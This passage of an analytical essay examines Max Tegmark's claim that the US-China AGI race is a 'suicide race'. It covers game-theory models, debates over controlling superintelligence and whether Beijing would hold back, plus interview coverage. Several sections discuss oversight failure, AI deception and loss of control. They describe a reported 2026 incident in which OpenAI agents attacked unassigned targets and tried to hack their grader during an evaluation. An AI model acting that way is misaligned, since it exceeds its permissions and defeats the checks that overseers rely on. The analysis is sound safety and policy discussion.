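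Their conclusion depends more on the claim that each side can influence the other. A payoff matrix treats the rival's choice as fixed, but a government that starts a crash program may provoke one abroad. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma at 5% and 5%, racing would certainly make the rival race too. Racing then has a payoff of −5. Holding back has a payoff of 0 if the rival also holds back and −14.5 if it races, so holding back is better if the chance that the rival does the same is at least two in three. Tegmark makes the same assumption about China's reaction to an American race. If that assumption is correct, his argument doesn't require the danger to be anywhere near 30%.

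### The "suicide region"

In January 2026 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an article that uses Tegmark's word "suicide" but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but race anyway, because each fears the other's victory more. Nobody would build an ordinary product with a 50% chance of exploding. But the article argues that when the winner takes everything and the whole world shares the risk, it is rational to ignore the risk and treat it as a "cost of doing business".

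The finance scholar David Tan developed the mathematics of this idea in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He assumes that a race is already underway, that the side finishing second gets practically nothing, and that a catastrophe would hit both sides equally. The harm from a catastrophe then appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out when each decides whether to deploy its system or wait. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the suicide region without slowing the race, since the racers act as before while more of what they do has a negative expected value. Tan likewise expects smaller AI disasters to fail as warnings, because they would leave the prize intact.

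The same cancellation happens in the worked example when q1 equals q2 and the rival is racing. It does not happen when the rival holds back or when joining the race adds danger. A state that starts the race alone at 30% still faces an expected loss of 23, and a worse catastrophe would increase that loss. Tan himself states the condition that waiting is worthless as a hedge if the second mover's chance of total loss is the same whatever it does. The article's advice to ignore the risk is therefore sound for a state that is sure its rival will finish and sure that its own haste does not change the risk, but few governments could be sure of both.

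Tan contrasts his result with a RAND Corporation model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference to timing, because players in the RAND model choose before the race begins, while players in his are already racing and assume the other side will accelerate.

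Tegmark could accept the idea of a suicide region. It fairly describes his fear that two governments will hurry toward an outcome neither wants. But he disputes that leaders who understood the payoffs would behave this way.

Explaining the danger could be enough if leaders race because they misunderstand it. If they race although they understand it, somebody has to change the payoffs, and the Lowy Institute article calls for restructuring the game instead of relying on trust. Tan proposes two ways to do this. One is to impose a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system, so that the harm no longer cancels out. It is hard to see who would impose this penalty on the United States or China, or on anyone after a real catastrophe, though Tan argues that the threat could still deter beforehand.

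His other proposal is for the winner to share the prize. In the worked example, if sharing reduced the stakes from plus or minus 10 to plus or minus 2, racing alone would be worthwhile only if the danger was below 2%. With q1 at 30%, staying out would become the better choice once a second racer added more than 1.4 percentage points of danger, down from seven.

### Where the thresholds lie

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a formal version of Tegmark's argument. It calculates how bad loss of control has to be before a state would pause out of self-interest. Its seven authors include Dung and Aguirre, and Aguirre is one of two affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

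The model assigns a value of 1 to winning safely and 1 − W to losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both sides lose C. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The model also includes the gap in capability between the two states and a measure of technological uncertainty, which determines how reliably a lead or extra speed decides the race.

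For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale), their formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game.
- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

On this scale, the payoffs in the worked example make C equal to 4.5, which puts the two states in an assurance game. If the uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. With the same payoffs, each state then does better to pause whatever its rival does, because rushing is less likely to decide the race and so less worth the risk. Neither uncertainty value comes from a measurement, so the model is not enough to determine which game the two countries are in.

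Unequal states can end up in what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose the uncertainty is low again and one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both behave alike. If C is 2, the leader should pause even if its rival races, since it will probably win anyway and has little to gain from taking risks. The laggard should race even if the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. This is the objection about China expressed mathematically, and it arises even though both states agree on how bad loss of control would be. A high enough C removes the problem, and in this example the laggard prefers to join a pause once C passes about 3.6.

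In this model, a state that pauses is still competing. It develops the technology slowly and with perfect safety, and it sometimes wins. When evenly matched states have low uncertainty, one that pauses against a racing rival still finishes first about 18% of the time, which lowers the overall chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%. Pausing therefore helps even if the rival refuses to pause. Under Tan's assumptions, waiting does not reduce the risk in this way, which explains much of why a greater danger encourages restraint in this model but not in Tan's. In Tegmark's proposal, a state that holds back does not build superintelligence until someone has solved the problem of control, so it would have no such chance of beating a reckless rival.

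### How bad it would be to come second

All of these results depend on how much worse it is to lose control than to lose to a rival, which is partly a question of values. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which restraint fails because a state treats the two as equally bad. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control. It believes that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival considers both outcomes equally bad, so it accepts the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one, even though the 10% risk is to the whole human species.

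The decision reverses if extinction is ten times as bad as defeat. Assume that China would be just as likely to lose control, and count defeat as −10 and extinction as −100. Building the machine then has an expected cost of 10, against 3.8 for holding back. (Winning brings no gain here, because such a state wants only to survive.)

The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning, co-written by Eric Schmidt, that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Schmidt had opposed the six-month pause because it would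 benefit China.

Losing the race may also be less terrible than the racers assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would allow a country to dominate the others. Complete military superiority might require a lead of many generations of AI, and a rival could prevent such a lead by stealing the leading model or sabotaging the data centers that run it. If so, the +10 and the −10 in the worked example would move closer to zero, which would have the same effect as sharing the prize. A state could then have good reason to stay out of the race even if the risk of catastrophe were much lower than Tegmark believes.

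## Whether the winner would lose control and whether a rival would stop

Tegmark's advice depends on his predictions that whoever builds AGI soon will lose control of it and that China will hold back in its own interest. A payoff table cannot establish either prediction. The predictions are connected, because a government that believes it could control a superintelligence has a motive to build one.

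### Why Tegmark expects the winner to lose control

In his October 2024 essay, Tegmark argues that people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He cites forecasts as evidence that AGI is close. Ten years earlier, most AI researchers had thought that AI as advanced as GPT-4 was decades away. By 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus expected weak AGI in 2027, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind thought AGI likely within 5 to 15 years. Some critics, such as Gary Marcus in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, think such forecasts were badly wrong, but progress has since sped up. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI.

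Tegmark says that companies mostly train models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The training may hide bad goals without changing them. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid that combines a language model with long-term memory, databases and other programs, and he thinks research on controlling hybrids has hardly begun.

He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such a system. If a company says it has a plan but must keep it from competitors, he will argue that the company is lying. He reasons that a company that loses the race is better off if the winner controls its AGI than if unaligned machines take over, so it should want its rivals to have the plan too. But a company that expects to win might still keep its methods secret, especially if they reveal how its models work. And the lack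 of a published plan is only weak evidence that nobody could make one.

Tegmark also wants any plan to quantify its risk. He points out that regulators require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001% per hour, and he gives the same figure per year for a nuclear reactor meltdown. In a later debate, he put the reactor limit at one meltdown in 10,000 years, which is a hundred times looser. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AGI.

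Tegmark's group has tried to estimate how often recursive oversight would fail. In this method, people supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves, which supervises a smarter one, and so on. The group's experiments set a weaker overseer, "Guard", against a stronger adversary, "Houdini". In Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a late-2025 debate with the policy adviser Dean Ball, Tegmark said the method failed 92% of the time in the most optimistic scenario. That figure covers one method under one set of assumptions, but Tegmark puts the overall chance of losing control above 90% if governments do not regulate. He says he would welcome a better method if somebody published one.

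Aguirre argues more broadly in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people could do essentially none of the things that controlling a superintelligence would require: understanding it, changing its goals, setting limits on its behavior, overriding its decisions and shutting it down in an emergency. One reason he gives is that control would be a contest with something faster and better at strategy than people are, and he expects any restraints they start with to fail.

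Aguirre argues that even perfect alignment would not give people control, because they would be too slow. He imagines a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does, so that almost a year of business passes in each week of her life. Even if her staff were entirely loyal, she could not follow what they were doing. Competition makes this worse, because racing companies have reasons to delegate more decisions to AI and to skip controls that slow them down. He concludes that the winner would "merely determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world".

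Even the Anthropic employee who writes the newsletter Import AI thought the study touched on some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

The example of the slow executive doesn't fully support the claim that both sides "lose massively". If her staff are loyal, the company may do very well for her even though she no longer runs it. The race is suicidal only if the machine also harms people, or if losing the power to decide is itself a massive loss. Tegmark and Aguirre believe losing that power is a massive loss, and a ruling party would probably agree, but someone who mainly fears extinction might not. Aguirre also allows that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers very gradually expanded formally verified systems (ones with mathematical proofs about their behavior). He thinks this would require companies to reverse almost everything they now do.

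### Whether safety requires a proof

Some readers of the October essay took up Tegmark's challenge. One proposed training a system on large synthetic datasets about human values before it became capable enough to deceive its evaluators. Tegmark replied that the plan contained no theorems, proofs or "quantitative risk bounds", and that launching AGI without them would be crazy given that airplanes need them.

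The reader thought people could be confident in a plan without proofs. He preferred several imperfect layers of protection, each of which catches some of what the others miss. He was willing to require developers to estimate less than a 1% chance that their AI would end the world. That threshold is ten thousand times the yearly limit that Tegmark's essay gives for reactors, so the two disagree about how safe AI must be as well as how to make it safe.

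Tegmark also cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers worked for years on how an AI could keep its goals while improving itself, but did not solve the problem. The reader answered that one group's failure is weak evidence about the others, and that only one approach has to succeed. This is true, but developers would have to recognize the right approach before anyone built superintelligence, and every serious competitor would have to use it.

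It is also unclear how much proofs can guarantee. Two researchers have a bet, due to be settled in 2027, on whether formal methods can produce three locks that nobody can open illegitimately.

In November 2026 Amodei replied to the pessimists that the size of the danger depends on how carefully a company trains its models, how well it can see inside them and whether it holds a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks the risks can be "very small" with the right choices. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

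Amodei gave a fuller argument in an earlier essay, where he wrote that pessimists tacitly assume AI will be "monomaniacally focused" on a single narrow goal. One critic in *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion of that essay, replied that this is a conclusion the pessimists have argued for carefully. The point matters because the usual argument for an AI takeover, that power helps with almost any goal, applies less clearly to a system whose goals are mixed and unstable.

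Amodei also says alignment research has only recently become productive. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because learning about alignment from the models of that time was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. So his optimism about control depends on companies having more time than a race would give them.

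### What the 2026 evidence shows

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the authors rated each study on whether it measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property and had results that would hold outside the laboratory.

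The review concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points toward the danger but has serious flaws. This rating is not a probability estimate. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but it remains unclear whether the models were pursuing goals or imitating patterns in artificial situations. The two available studies on self-copying had opposing results. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness (roughly, knowing what they are and what situation they are in), but this finding may already be out of date because the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

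Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, yet their conclusion is much more cautious than Tegmark's. They also say the studies they chose probably overrepresent striking positive results, but they do not think weak evidence should reassure anyone. No study received a high rating for realism, and perhaps no study of the most dangerous abilities ever will, because responsible researchers cannot give an AI a real chance to escape.

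Something like a realistic test happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei described them as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation was scored. Similar but less severe incidents happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

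The break-in is a counterexample to the claim that AI misbehaves only in contrived experiments. But it was far from the permanent loss of control that Tegmark predicts, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale from "deviation", which is mild and easy to interrupt, to "strict" loss of control, which is severe and hard to reverse. The July incident was near the mild end. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

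None of this settles the disagreement, because both sides expected current systems to misbehave. They disagree about whether developers can fix the faults before the systems become too capable to correct, and no test of a weaker system can establish whether they can.

### The entente strategy and the fear of permanent dictatorship

Amodei described his version of the entente strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition of democracies would scale AI quickly, secure its supply of chips, and keep adversaries from getting chips or chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the same deal.

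Every step of the strategy requires the coalition to control its AI. Without that control, it has no military advantage to threaten anyone with and no benefits to share. Tegmark notes that the strategy's supporters accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and disagree with him only in predicting that they will keep control.

Some people would accept a serious risk of losing control because they think dictatorship is the more likely disaster. One reader of Tegmark's essay guessed that Amodei put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and the chance of more or less eternal authoritarian rule at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Others might think such a dictatorship would be worse than extinction.

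Another reader pointed out that the probabilities of these disasters are linked, since a dictator can use AI to rule forever only if people still control the AI:

P(dictatorship) = P(people keep control) × P(dictatorship, if people keep control)

Suppose that Tegmark and a supporter of the entente both see a 70% chance of permanent dictatorship if people keep control of superintelligence. If the supporter puts the chance of keeping control at 85% and Tegmark puts it at 8%, the overall chance of permanent dictatorship is about 60% for the supporter and less than 6% for Tegmark. So they could be equally afraid of dictators and still disagree completely about whether to race.

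Tegmark answered that even someone who thinks dictatorship is much more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He thinks both countries could continue developing controllable AI while nuclear deterrence kept each from trying to conquer the other.

Solving the control problem would not necessarily save democracy either. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma: if AGI does not share human goals, it may seize power, but if it obeys people, those people gain unparalleled power. They could use AGI to take over covertly, or to manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders. This would be as true of an American company or president as of the Chinese Communist Party. Rendall and colleagues also point out that at most one side can win a race to superintelligence. That side might not be the United States, so a country that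 races to prevent a Chinese dictatorship may help to bring one about.

### Whether Beijing would stop

In the debate, Tegmark supported his claim about the Party's self-interest with a story he had heard from Elon Musk. In the spring of 2023, Musk told some senior Chinese officials that if anyone in China built a superintelligence, it would run the country instead of the Party. Musk remembered "a lot of long faces". Tegmark said China introduced its first AI regulations within about a month.

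The story is secondhand, and the timing does not show that the warning caused the rules. China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, so the rules were not its first AI regulations.

Better evidence comes from *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024) by Brakel, who was the institute's director of policy. He named several prominent Chinese figures who had warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity, including Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award for computer science, and Xue Lan, who led the state's expert committee on AI governance. President Xi Jinping had sent Yao a letter praising his work in June 2024, and AI risk had come up at a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in July. China had also taken part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and two weeks later Xi and President Biden agreed to open a channel for discussing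 AI.

But Brakel also named influential opponents of restraint, including Science and Technology Minister Yin Hejun and Zhu Songchun, who directed a state-backed program to develop AGI. Brakel thought the more cautious voices were winning "for now". Unlike Tegmark, he wrote that it would be foolish to pursue cooperation if China was going to race regardless.

Zhu's program also exposes a gap in Tegmark's argument. The Party may well stop a private company from building a superintelligence, but it might not stop one of its own laboratories. One reader of the October essay suggested that both countries could impose safety standards on consumer products while secretly developing AGI for their armed forces. The Party's desire for control would restrain it only if it believed that even its own scientists would lose control, and would be a reason to build if it thought they would keep it.

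The signs from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, one of China's leading AI companies, signed the institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence, according to Cognitive Revolution, although the company has kept competing. Amodei praised the White House for steps toward a hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents. A more skeptical analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a conditional pause as part of a long effort to position the company through defense work, cybersecurity and policy advocacy. It also noted that the proposal required laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification, so both the United States and China would have to take part.

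The proposals that governments and companies have been discussing mostly make one side's restraint depend on the other's, whereas Tegmark predicts unilateral restraint. The American government also wants to stay in power, but so far that has not led it to forbid superintelligence.

### Tool AI and national standards

Instead of racing, Tegmark proposes going "full steam ahead" with controllable tool AI, such as AI for medical research, self-driving cars and most current military AI. He thinks such tools can provide nearly everything people want from AI, so people would lose little by waiting another couple of decades for AGI.

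Each country would adopt safety standards for its own benefit, as it already does for medicines and airplanes. The standards would come in tiers, with light rules for a translation program and strict ones for a system that designs proteins. A company would have to show that its product met the standard before selling it, and would need approval even to develop the most dangerous systems. AGI could not meet the standard today, but a company that learned to control it could apply for approval and earn a fortune. Tegmark expects that once the United States and China both had such rules, they would harmonize them and press other countries to adopt similar ones.

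In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses of AI. Tegmark's plan is easier to start because it doesn't need a treaty first, but without one it depends on his prediction about Beijing.

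One reader of the October essay objected that Tegmark had only given safe AI a new name. Most people take "tool AI" to mean something like a hammer, which does nothing until somebody picks it up. Tegmark's definition would include an agent that works independently for weeks, as long as people can control it. The reader found the word confusing and thought the advice was little more than "build AI safely", without enough detail to act on.

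The objection is right about the word, but it overlooks that Tegmark's rules would shift the burden of proof, which is a real policy whatever the products are called. Today a company may release a system unless somebody can show that it is dangerous. Tegmark answered that under his rules, a company could release a system only if it gave a quantitative guarantee that the system was controllable.

It is less clear which products would meet the standards. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is easy to control because it does only one thing. Another reader asked about o1, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, for which nobody could offer confident quantitative guarantees. The reader thought tool AI would deliver far less than Tegmark promised if the standards excluded models like that. But admitting them without guarantees would give the standards the same weakness that Tegmark criticizes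 in the companies' own plans.

Enforcement would also become harder. As chips and algorithms improve, the hardware needed for dangerous AI could shrink from a large data center to a home computer. One reader thought governments would then have to confiscate powerful personal computers and inspect one another's secret military sites, and doubted that any would do so.

### The debate with Dean Ball

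Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In late 2025, he and Tegmark debated the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence on Liron Shapira's show *Doom Debates*. When Shapira asked each for the probability of doom, Tegmark gave his figure of more than 90% and Ball said about 0.01%.

The two numbers measure different things. Tegmark estimated the chance that people would lose control if governments did nothing. Ball estimated the chance that AI would seize the world and kill large numbers of people, and he later wrote that he had made up his answer on the spot because he did not take the concept seriously. But they clearly disagree about the danger, and Ball gave several reasons for his view.

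Ball thought it unlikely that a company would release a model that looked capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark compared this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness whose makers had not known that it would cause birth defects. He claimed that it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. It actually harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Very few were American because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the drug, a fact that would have supported Tegmark's argument better than the figure he gave. The Hugging Face break-in later revealed another weakness in Ball's reply, because those agents did their damage during a test, and a company's caution about what it releases does not prevent harm during testing.

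Ball also denied that self-improving AI must get out of control. He said people have used iron tools to make better iron and computers to design better computers, and have never lost control of either process. Tegmark answered that people had always been part of those loops and had set their pace. His example of a loop without people was the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, in which one splitting atom sets off two, then four, then eight.

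This dispute rested on a disagreement about who must prove what. Ball wanted to see a specific path from an AI ability to a harm. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. He changed his mind about some of those risks when o1 showed much stronger reasoning, and he supported the narrower SB 53 a year after opposing the first bill. He said he would treat extinction the same way, and offered to support a test for it if somebody could design one. Tegmark thought this approach had worked for cars and fire, where people could learn from their mistakes, but that the first mistake with superintelligence could leave no chance to learn from it.

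Ball worried more about the regulator. He argued that researchers cannot learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would leave that work to one specially licensed group, perhaps a "global governmental cartel". He added that workers and companies with something to lose could use a licensing system to block useful AI. He thought licensing would also make his nightmare more likely, in which a small elite controls the technology, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has very little power over their own lives. Tegmark had no full answer, but he said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the government.

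They disagreed less about China than one might expect. Tegmark distinguished a race for economic and military dominance, which countries win by building controllable tools, from a race to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He calls only the second a suicide race, and he praised the Action Plan for describing the first and never mentioning superintelligence. Ball thought slowing down would hurt the United States if others did not, and he doubted that countries would cooperate on a ban. But he also said, "I don't really even know what losing the AI race to China means", and called Chinese dominance a bad outcome but not his nightmare. He never seriously challenged Tegmark's prediction that Beijing would stop, so the debate tested it much less than the prediction about control.

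### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay moves the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the decision.

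People who oppose slowing down often say that a company or country cannot do it alone because its rivals will take its place. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay set Anthropic back a full six weeks, it would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead over China. The setback may be smaller, because the delay affects only one stage of training.

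A leading company can slow down a little without waiting for anyone else. Some readers wondered whether Anthropic had slowed down, since it might have just finished training one generation of models and been ready to spend the time refining them anyway. Another reader replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Outsiders may eventually be able to check this, because the company has begun giving independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.

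Amodei still rejects stopping altogether. Anthropic has long described its work as "a calculated bet" (quoted by Lawfare) that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier. One commenter on the delay illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic makes the world less safe by dropping out. The calculation assumes that the others will race just as fast without Anthropic, and that Anthropic is the safer builder. Mowshowitz doubts that the bet is a good one, because a company that races to set an example of safety also encourages its rivals to race.

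Tegmark's opponents can therefore point out that even Anthropic, the most worried of the leading companies, delayed its work by only weeks. Tegmark can answer that the company slowed down without a treaty or a promise from China. But Anthropic is still in the race and plans to start training its next model in January.

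## The claim in interviews, on stage and on television

Ball spent a whole debate arguing with Tegmark, but few of Tegmark's interviewers questioned the phrase "suicide race". He tended to use it when the conversation turned to China, whoever had raised the subject. On the Fridman podcast he talked mostly about companies, but at least one person still took the line to be about China. In a comment on Madhav's *The case for halting AI development*, a summary of the episode, this reader found it a compelling answer to people on Twitter who thought the United States must push ahead to avoid falling behind.

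### Lisbon, November 2024

Tegmark used the phrase at least three times in one week at Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon. He appeared on a panel with Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer of Hugging Face, apparently on the opening night, November 11. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, who runs *The Atlantic*, asked how America should respond to the rapid development of AI, given China. Tegmark answered that the two countries were in a suicide race, not an arms race. He said that whoever gets AGI first will lose control to a "future machine species" and "ruin it for everyone". He then repeated his prediction that both governments would restrain their own companies in order to keep their power.

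In Web Summit's account of its own event, *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, Thompson drops the point and asks Wolf about keeping Hugging Face's tools away from autocratic countries. Wolf replies that his company is hard to reach from China, but that China is hard to ignore because it is producing the best open-source models. A government afraid of losing control of AI might have objected to companies giving such models away, although hardly anyone thought the models of 2024 could overthrow a government.

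Wolf also complained that people have a "fake vision" of AI, imagining either an apocalypse in which robots kill everyone or a utopia in which everybody loves each other and machines help. He expected AI to be much like the internet and end up everywhere. He and Tegmark could both be right, since ordinary AI could spread like the internet for years before anyone built a superintelligence. The organizers do not quote Wolf on whether the first country to build AGI would lose control of it. In July 2026 his company was the target of the OpenAI agents' break-in, which fits neither the apocalypse nor the utopia he described.

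On November 12 Tegmark used the line in a talk of his own, where he answered the objection about China before anyone raised it. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he called the AGI race a "Hopium War" and a suicide race, quoted *WarGames*, and then said that no government, "including the Chinese government", had an incentive to build something that would take away its power. That week he also gave Euronews a version of the line in an interview about Elon Musk's influence on Trump, which Davies (2024) reported in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*.

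### Two races on Glenn Beck's program

Tegmark explained the phrase at greater length to the conservative radio host Glenn Beck. The transcript, *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, is undated, but Beck told listeners that the institute's statement on superintelligence had come out "a couple of hours ago", which puts the interview on October 22, 2025.

Beck asked how anyone could stop superintelligence when China and the United States were both rushing toward it. Tegmark talked first about Sam Altman's old blog post on merging people with machines, and Beck had to ask again. Tegmark then gave human cloning as an example of a profitable technology that the world had decided not to use. Beck recalled that somebody in China had tried it. Tegmark welcomed the reminder and made the same point about the man's imprisonment as he had to Fridman. (The scientist, He Jiankui, had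 edited the genes of embryos. He had not cloned anyone.)

Tegmark separated the race for economic and military dominance from the race to build a superintelligence nobody can control, as he did in the debate with Ball. He told Beck that "we Americans" won the race for dominance against the Soviet Union in the Cold War, but that both sides declined to race to put the most nuclear craters in the other country. Reagan did not have to hug anybody or extract a promise, Tegmark said, because each side knew that a nuclear attack would be suicide and knew that the other side knew it.

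The nuclear comparison supports only part of Tegmark's argument. The superpowers refrained from firing nuclear weapons, but they raced to build them and had tens of thousands at the peak. Tegmark thinks that building a superintelligence would itself be fatal, so he needs a precedent in which rivals decided not to build. The nuclear danger was also much easier to see. Both governments knew the other could retaliate, whereas people still dispute whether a superintelligence would escape its makers' control.

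Beck did not raise any of this. He restated the argument, saying that the Chinese leaders were "control freaks" who would know they were going to lose control, and Tegmark replied "exactly" three times. Beck was more worried about private laboratories with money and computing power. He was also campaigning alongside Tegmark for the statement, which he had signed and urged his listeners to sign.

### Interviews where the phrase did not come up

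Five days later public radio's The World published *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, an interview with Tegmark about the same statement. The host, Marco Werman, asked why superintelligence was threatening, why companies wanted it and whether people could simply pull the plug. In the published version, Werman does not ask about China and Tegmark does not say "suicide race". The editors condensed the conversation, so they may have cut something, but the published questions gave Tegmark little reason to use the phrase.

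When asked why companies would give their power away to a machine, Tegmark said that their chief executives tell him privately that superintelligence is more or less inevitable, and so dangerous that "only I can do it safely". This is the same reasoning as the objection about China, applied to rival companies. Tegmark could have answered, as he had told Fridman in 2023, that the careful company would lose control like any other. He did not reply to the executives' reasoning and moved on to his comparison with wild animals, in which a superintelligence would stand above people as people stand above lions.

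Werman's question about the plug was one of the few real challenges in these interviews. Tegmark answered that nobody would expect to unplug an invading alien fleet or a heat-seeking missile. But a missile belongs to an enemy and is already in the air, while a new AI system starts out in its developer's data center. The comparison shows why an escaped system would be hard to stop, but not that the developer would fail to notice in time.

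CNBC's podcast *Beyond the Valley* recorded Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio at Davos in January 2025 and released the episode on February 4. The chapter list in CNBC Africa's *Fears around uncontrollable AI are growing* (2025) covers whether Musk could help Trump reduce the risks and whether American rules would move closer to Europe's, but not China. CNBC's write-up, which survives in a repost, Newsio's *‘Dangerous proposition’* (2025), does not contain the phrase "suicide race". Bengio argued that every scenario in which things go badly depends on the AI having its own goals. Tegmark talked about tool AI and safety standards, and called it "clearly insane" to build something far smarter than people before learning to control it.

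Two months earlier CNBC had published a report on China's AI policy, based on a November interview with Tegmark, in which he did call the AGI race a suicide race. The report also contains the most direct challenge to his prediction about Beijing. In Newsio's repost, *China's AI balancing act* (2024), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says that she "would not count on China" to limit its AI out of fear for Party rule. She said that similar predictions about the internet had all proved false, and that she expected China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it could do at home. The report does not include a reply from Tegmark.

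On June 3, 2025, Epoch TV, the video arm of a newspaper hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, released Jan Jekielek's hour-long interview with Max Tegmark. The outlet's description, The Epoch Times' *Max Tegmark on AI Superintelligence* (2025), lists among its questions where the US-China AI race is headed and whether the concerns are overblown. It quotes Tegmark only on the problem of control, so it doesn't show how he answered the question about China.

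### Answering the question in other words

Tegmark has also answered the objection about China without using the phrase "suicide race". In the spring of 2023, soon after his essay in *TIME*, he spoke to David Sirota, a left-wing journalist who helped create *Don't Look Up*, in the free episode of The Lever's *Lever Time*. Tegmark himself brought up "But China" as the most common response to calls to slow down, and guessed that Chinese researchers hear the same thing about America. He described arms races as another result of Moloch, the competitive pressure he had described to Fridman. Sirota later asked him to go through the industry's arguments from the *TIME* essay, which would have led naturally to the suicide race, but Tegmark used the time to explain what the asteroid was.

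At the end of April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill with Tegmark, the computer scientist David Krueger and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders asked Tegmark what he would say to companies that oppose laws protecting children on the grounds that America would lose the AI race. Tegmark spoke about Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and said that legalizing such harm because of China made no sense. He later said that whoever reaches superintelligence first has "the honor" of losing control of the Earth to "some weird alien robot species".

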